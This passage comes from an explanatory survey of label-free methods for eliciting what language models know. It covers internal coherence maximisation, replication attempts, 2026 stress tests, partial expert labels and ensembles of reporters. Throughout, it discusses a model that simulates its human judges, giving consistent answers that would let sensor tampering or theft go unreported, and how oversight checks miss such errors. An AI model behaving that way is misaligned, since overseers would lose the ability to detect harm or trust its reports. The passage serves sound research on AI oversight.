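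Like the consistency objectives described earlier, these checks miss errors that the model makes consistently. If a model makes independent random errors on 5 per cent of statements and 5 per cent of their negations, asking about both exposes 95 per cent of its errors on the statements. If it believes the opposite of the truth on those topics, the check exposes none. Christiano and colleagues note that a human simulator also gives consistent answers, because it looks for a story that explains what the camera shows.

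*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats debate and several label-free methods as ways to make a model's answers jointly more probable according to the pretrained model. It states as a theorem that these methods succeed under the assumption that the pretrained model is already a good approximation to the process that generates the data. The methods therefore rely on the pretrained model in place of the trusted labels.

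### Eliciting what the model knows without labels

The method that Wen and colleagues propose, internal coherence maximisation, looks for a set of labels $D$ that the model finds easy to predict from one another. The labels get the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \text{ without example } i\big) \;-\; I(D),$$

where $P$ is the pretrained model's probability for label $y_i$ after it has seen the other labelled examples, $I(D)$ counts contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Without the second term, giving every example the same label could score well.

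The search starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and occasionally keeps it if the score falls, but less often as the search goes on. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the finished labels or puts them in its prompt.

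| Task | Comparison labels | Accuracy with comparison labels (%) | Accuracy without external labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is a solution right? | Gold | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA: is an answer true? | Gold | 92.0 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca: which answer is better? | One person per pair | 65.5 | 68.0 |
| Blog posts: which author is male? | Gold | 80.5 | 79.7 |

The blog task is closest to the central example, because people are bad at it and the bloggers had stated their gender. Five annotators were right on about 60 per cent of 100 test pairs, and on 54 per cent of the 48 pairs they labelled for use in prompts. Models prompted with those human labels did much worse than models prompted with gold labels or with labels the algorithm produced.

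The Alpaca result is different because its test labels are the majority vote of four people. The label-free method agreed with that majority more often than training on single human labels did. This suggests that the method avoided individual labelers' mistakes, but it can't show that the model's judgments were better than the majority's.

Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant, based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained without human labels. On average, it scored about as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another of Anthropic's reward models did the scoring, so the comparison depends on that model's judgement. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic says the method doesn't work with long inputs and still needs human input, such as a description of the task.

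Shrivastava and colleagues found that much simpler methods achieve most of the gain. They used the model's first answers as examples in a prompt, asked again, and removed contradictions between rounds. This recovered 83 to 100 per cent of the improvement from correctly labelled examples on GSM8K, Alpaca and TruthfulQA. Even examples with random labels recovered 53 to 93 per cent, which suggests that the examples helped mainly by showing the model the task. On the blog posts, they measured about 75 per cent accuracy with no examples and 78 per cent with correctly labelled ones, so the model's advantage over people hardly depended on the elicitation method.

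They also had trouble reproducing the original algorithm. With the published code, its labels on Alpaca reached about 75 per cent accuracy, then fell to 46 per cent before it had labelled 256 examples. A developer without correct labels would not know when to stop. A model's own labels can bring out what it already knows, but correct labels can also teach it something new. When the researchers increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by about ten points, while the simpler label-free methods they tested gained less, gained nothing or collapsed.

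### The 2026 stress tests

Label-free methods look for the clearest pattern in a model's answers, which may not be truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* by adding distractions to GSM8K. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The loss seems to depend on how prominent the distraction is to the model.

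In another test, the prompt was a question about whether political statements were factually correct. Almost every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. This is close to the failure Christiano and colleagues describe, because a widespread human belief, like political leaning, could be a clearer pattern than the truth.

In one of the tests that changed the mix of examples, the task was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones, and 99 or 100 per cent of the training commands were safe. No method had an AUC above 0.75 except easy-to-hard training, in which Canavan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on correctly labelled comparisons of numbers. Its AUC was 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 with one of 8 billion.

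The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the opinions. If a method's scores varied equally on both, the maths would account for 50 per cent of the total variance. The figure was below 60 per cent for every method, including some that judged the maths well. A developer could not use these scores to find the questions the model cannot answer.

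A label-free classifier can separate statements into two groups without identifying which group is true. Canavan and colleagues used the correct answers to decide, which favoured the methods that rely on such classifiers. The choice takes only one bit of trusted information, but getting it wrong would reverse every answer. On the other hand, they did not test fine-tuning, and they replaced the algorithm of Wen and colleagues with a related one that needs less compute. Combining several classifiers, or adding labelled easy questions, helped only in some tests. On real superhuman tasks, the developer would not have the correct answers needed to notice such failures.

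### Keeping more than one answer

A developer can record how likely the human label and the model's label are each to be right, instead of choosing one and treating it as certain. In the central example, the model's answer would get a probability of 0.77 where the two disagree, and the shared answer would get 0.99 where they agree. But the 0.77 would rise to 1.00 if people also made all of the model's errors, so the developer has to know how accurate both are and how much their errors overlap.

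Experts can also give partial labels. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers tasks too broad for any single expert to check, and uses complementary labels, which state what the answer is not. A heart specialist might rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. Such labels don't force anyone to guess outside their field, but they carry little information. With ten equally likely answers, ruling out one gives about a twentieth of the information in a full label. The approach also relies on experts knowing the limits of their competence, and experts in a field who share a blind spot would still give wrong labels.

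Christiano and colleagues suggest training many reporters, using different people's labels, different training methods and a small amount of extremely careful data, and treating an action as dangerous if any reporter reports that the sensors have been tampered with. A reporter that raises an alarm where a person would see nothing wrong is probably not simulating a person. But using many reporters increases false alarms. If ten reporters each raised one on 1 per cent of safe actions, independently of one another, the system would stop nearly 10 per cent of safe actions. And if all ten have learned to simulate their judges, none will report a theft that the judges would miss.
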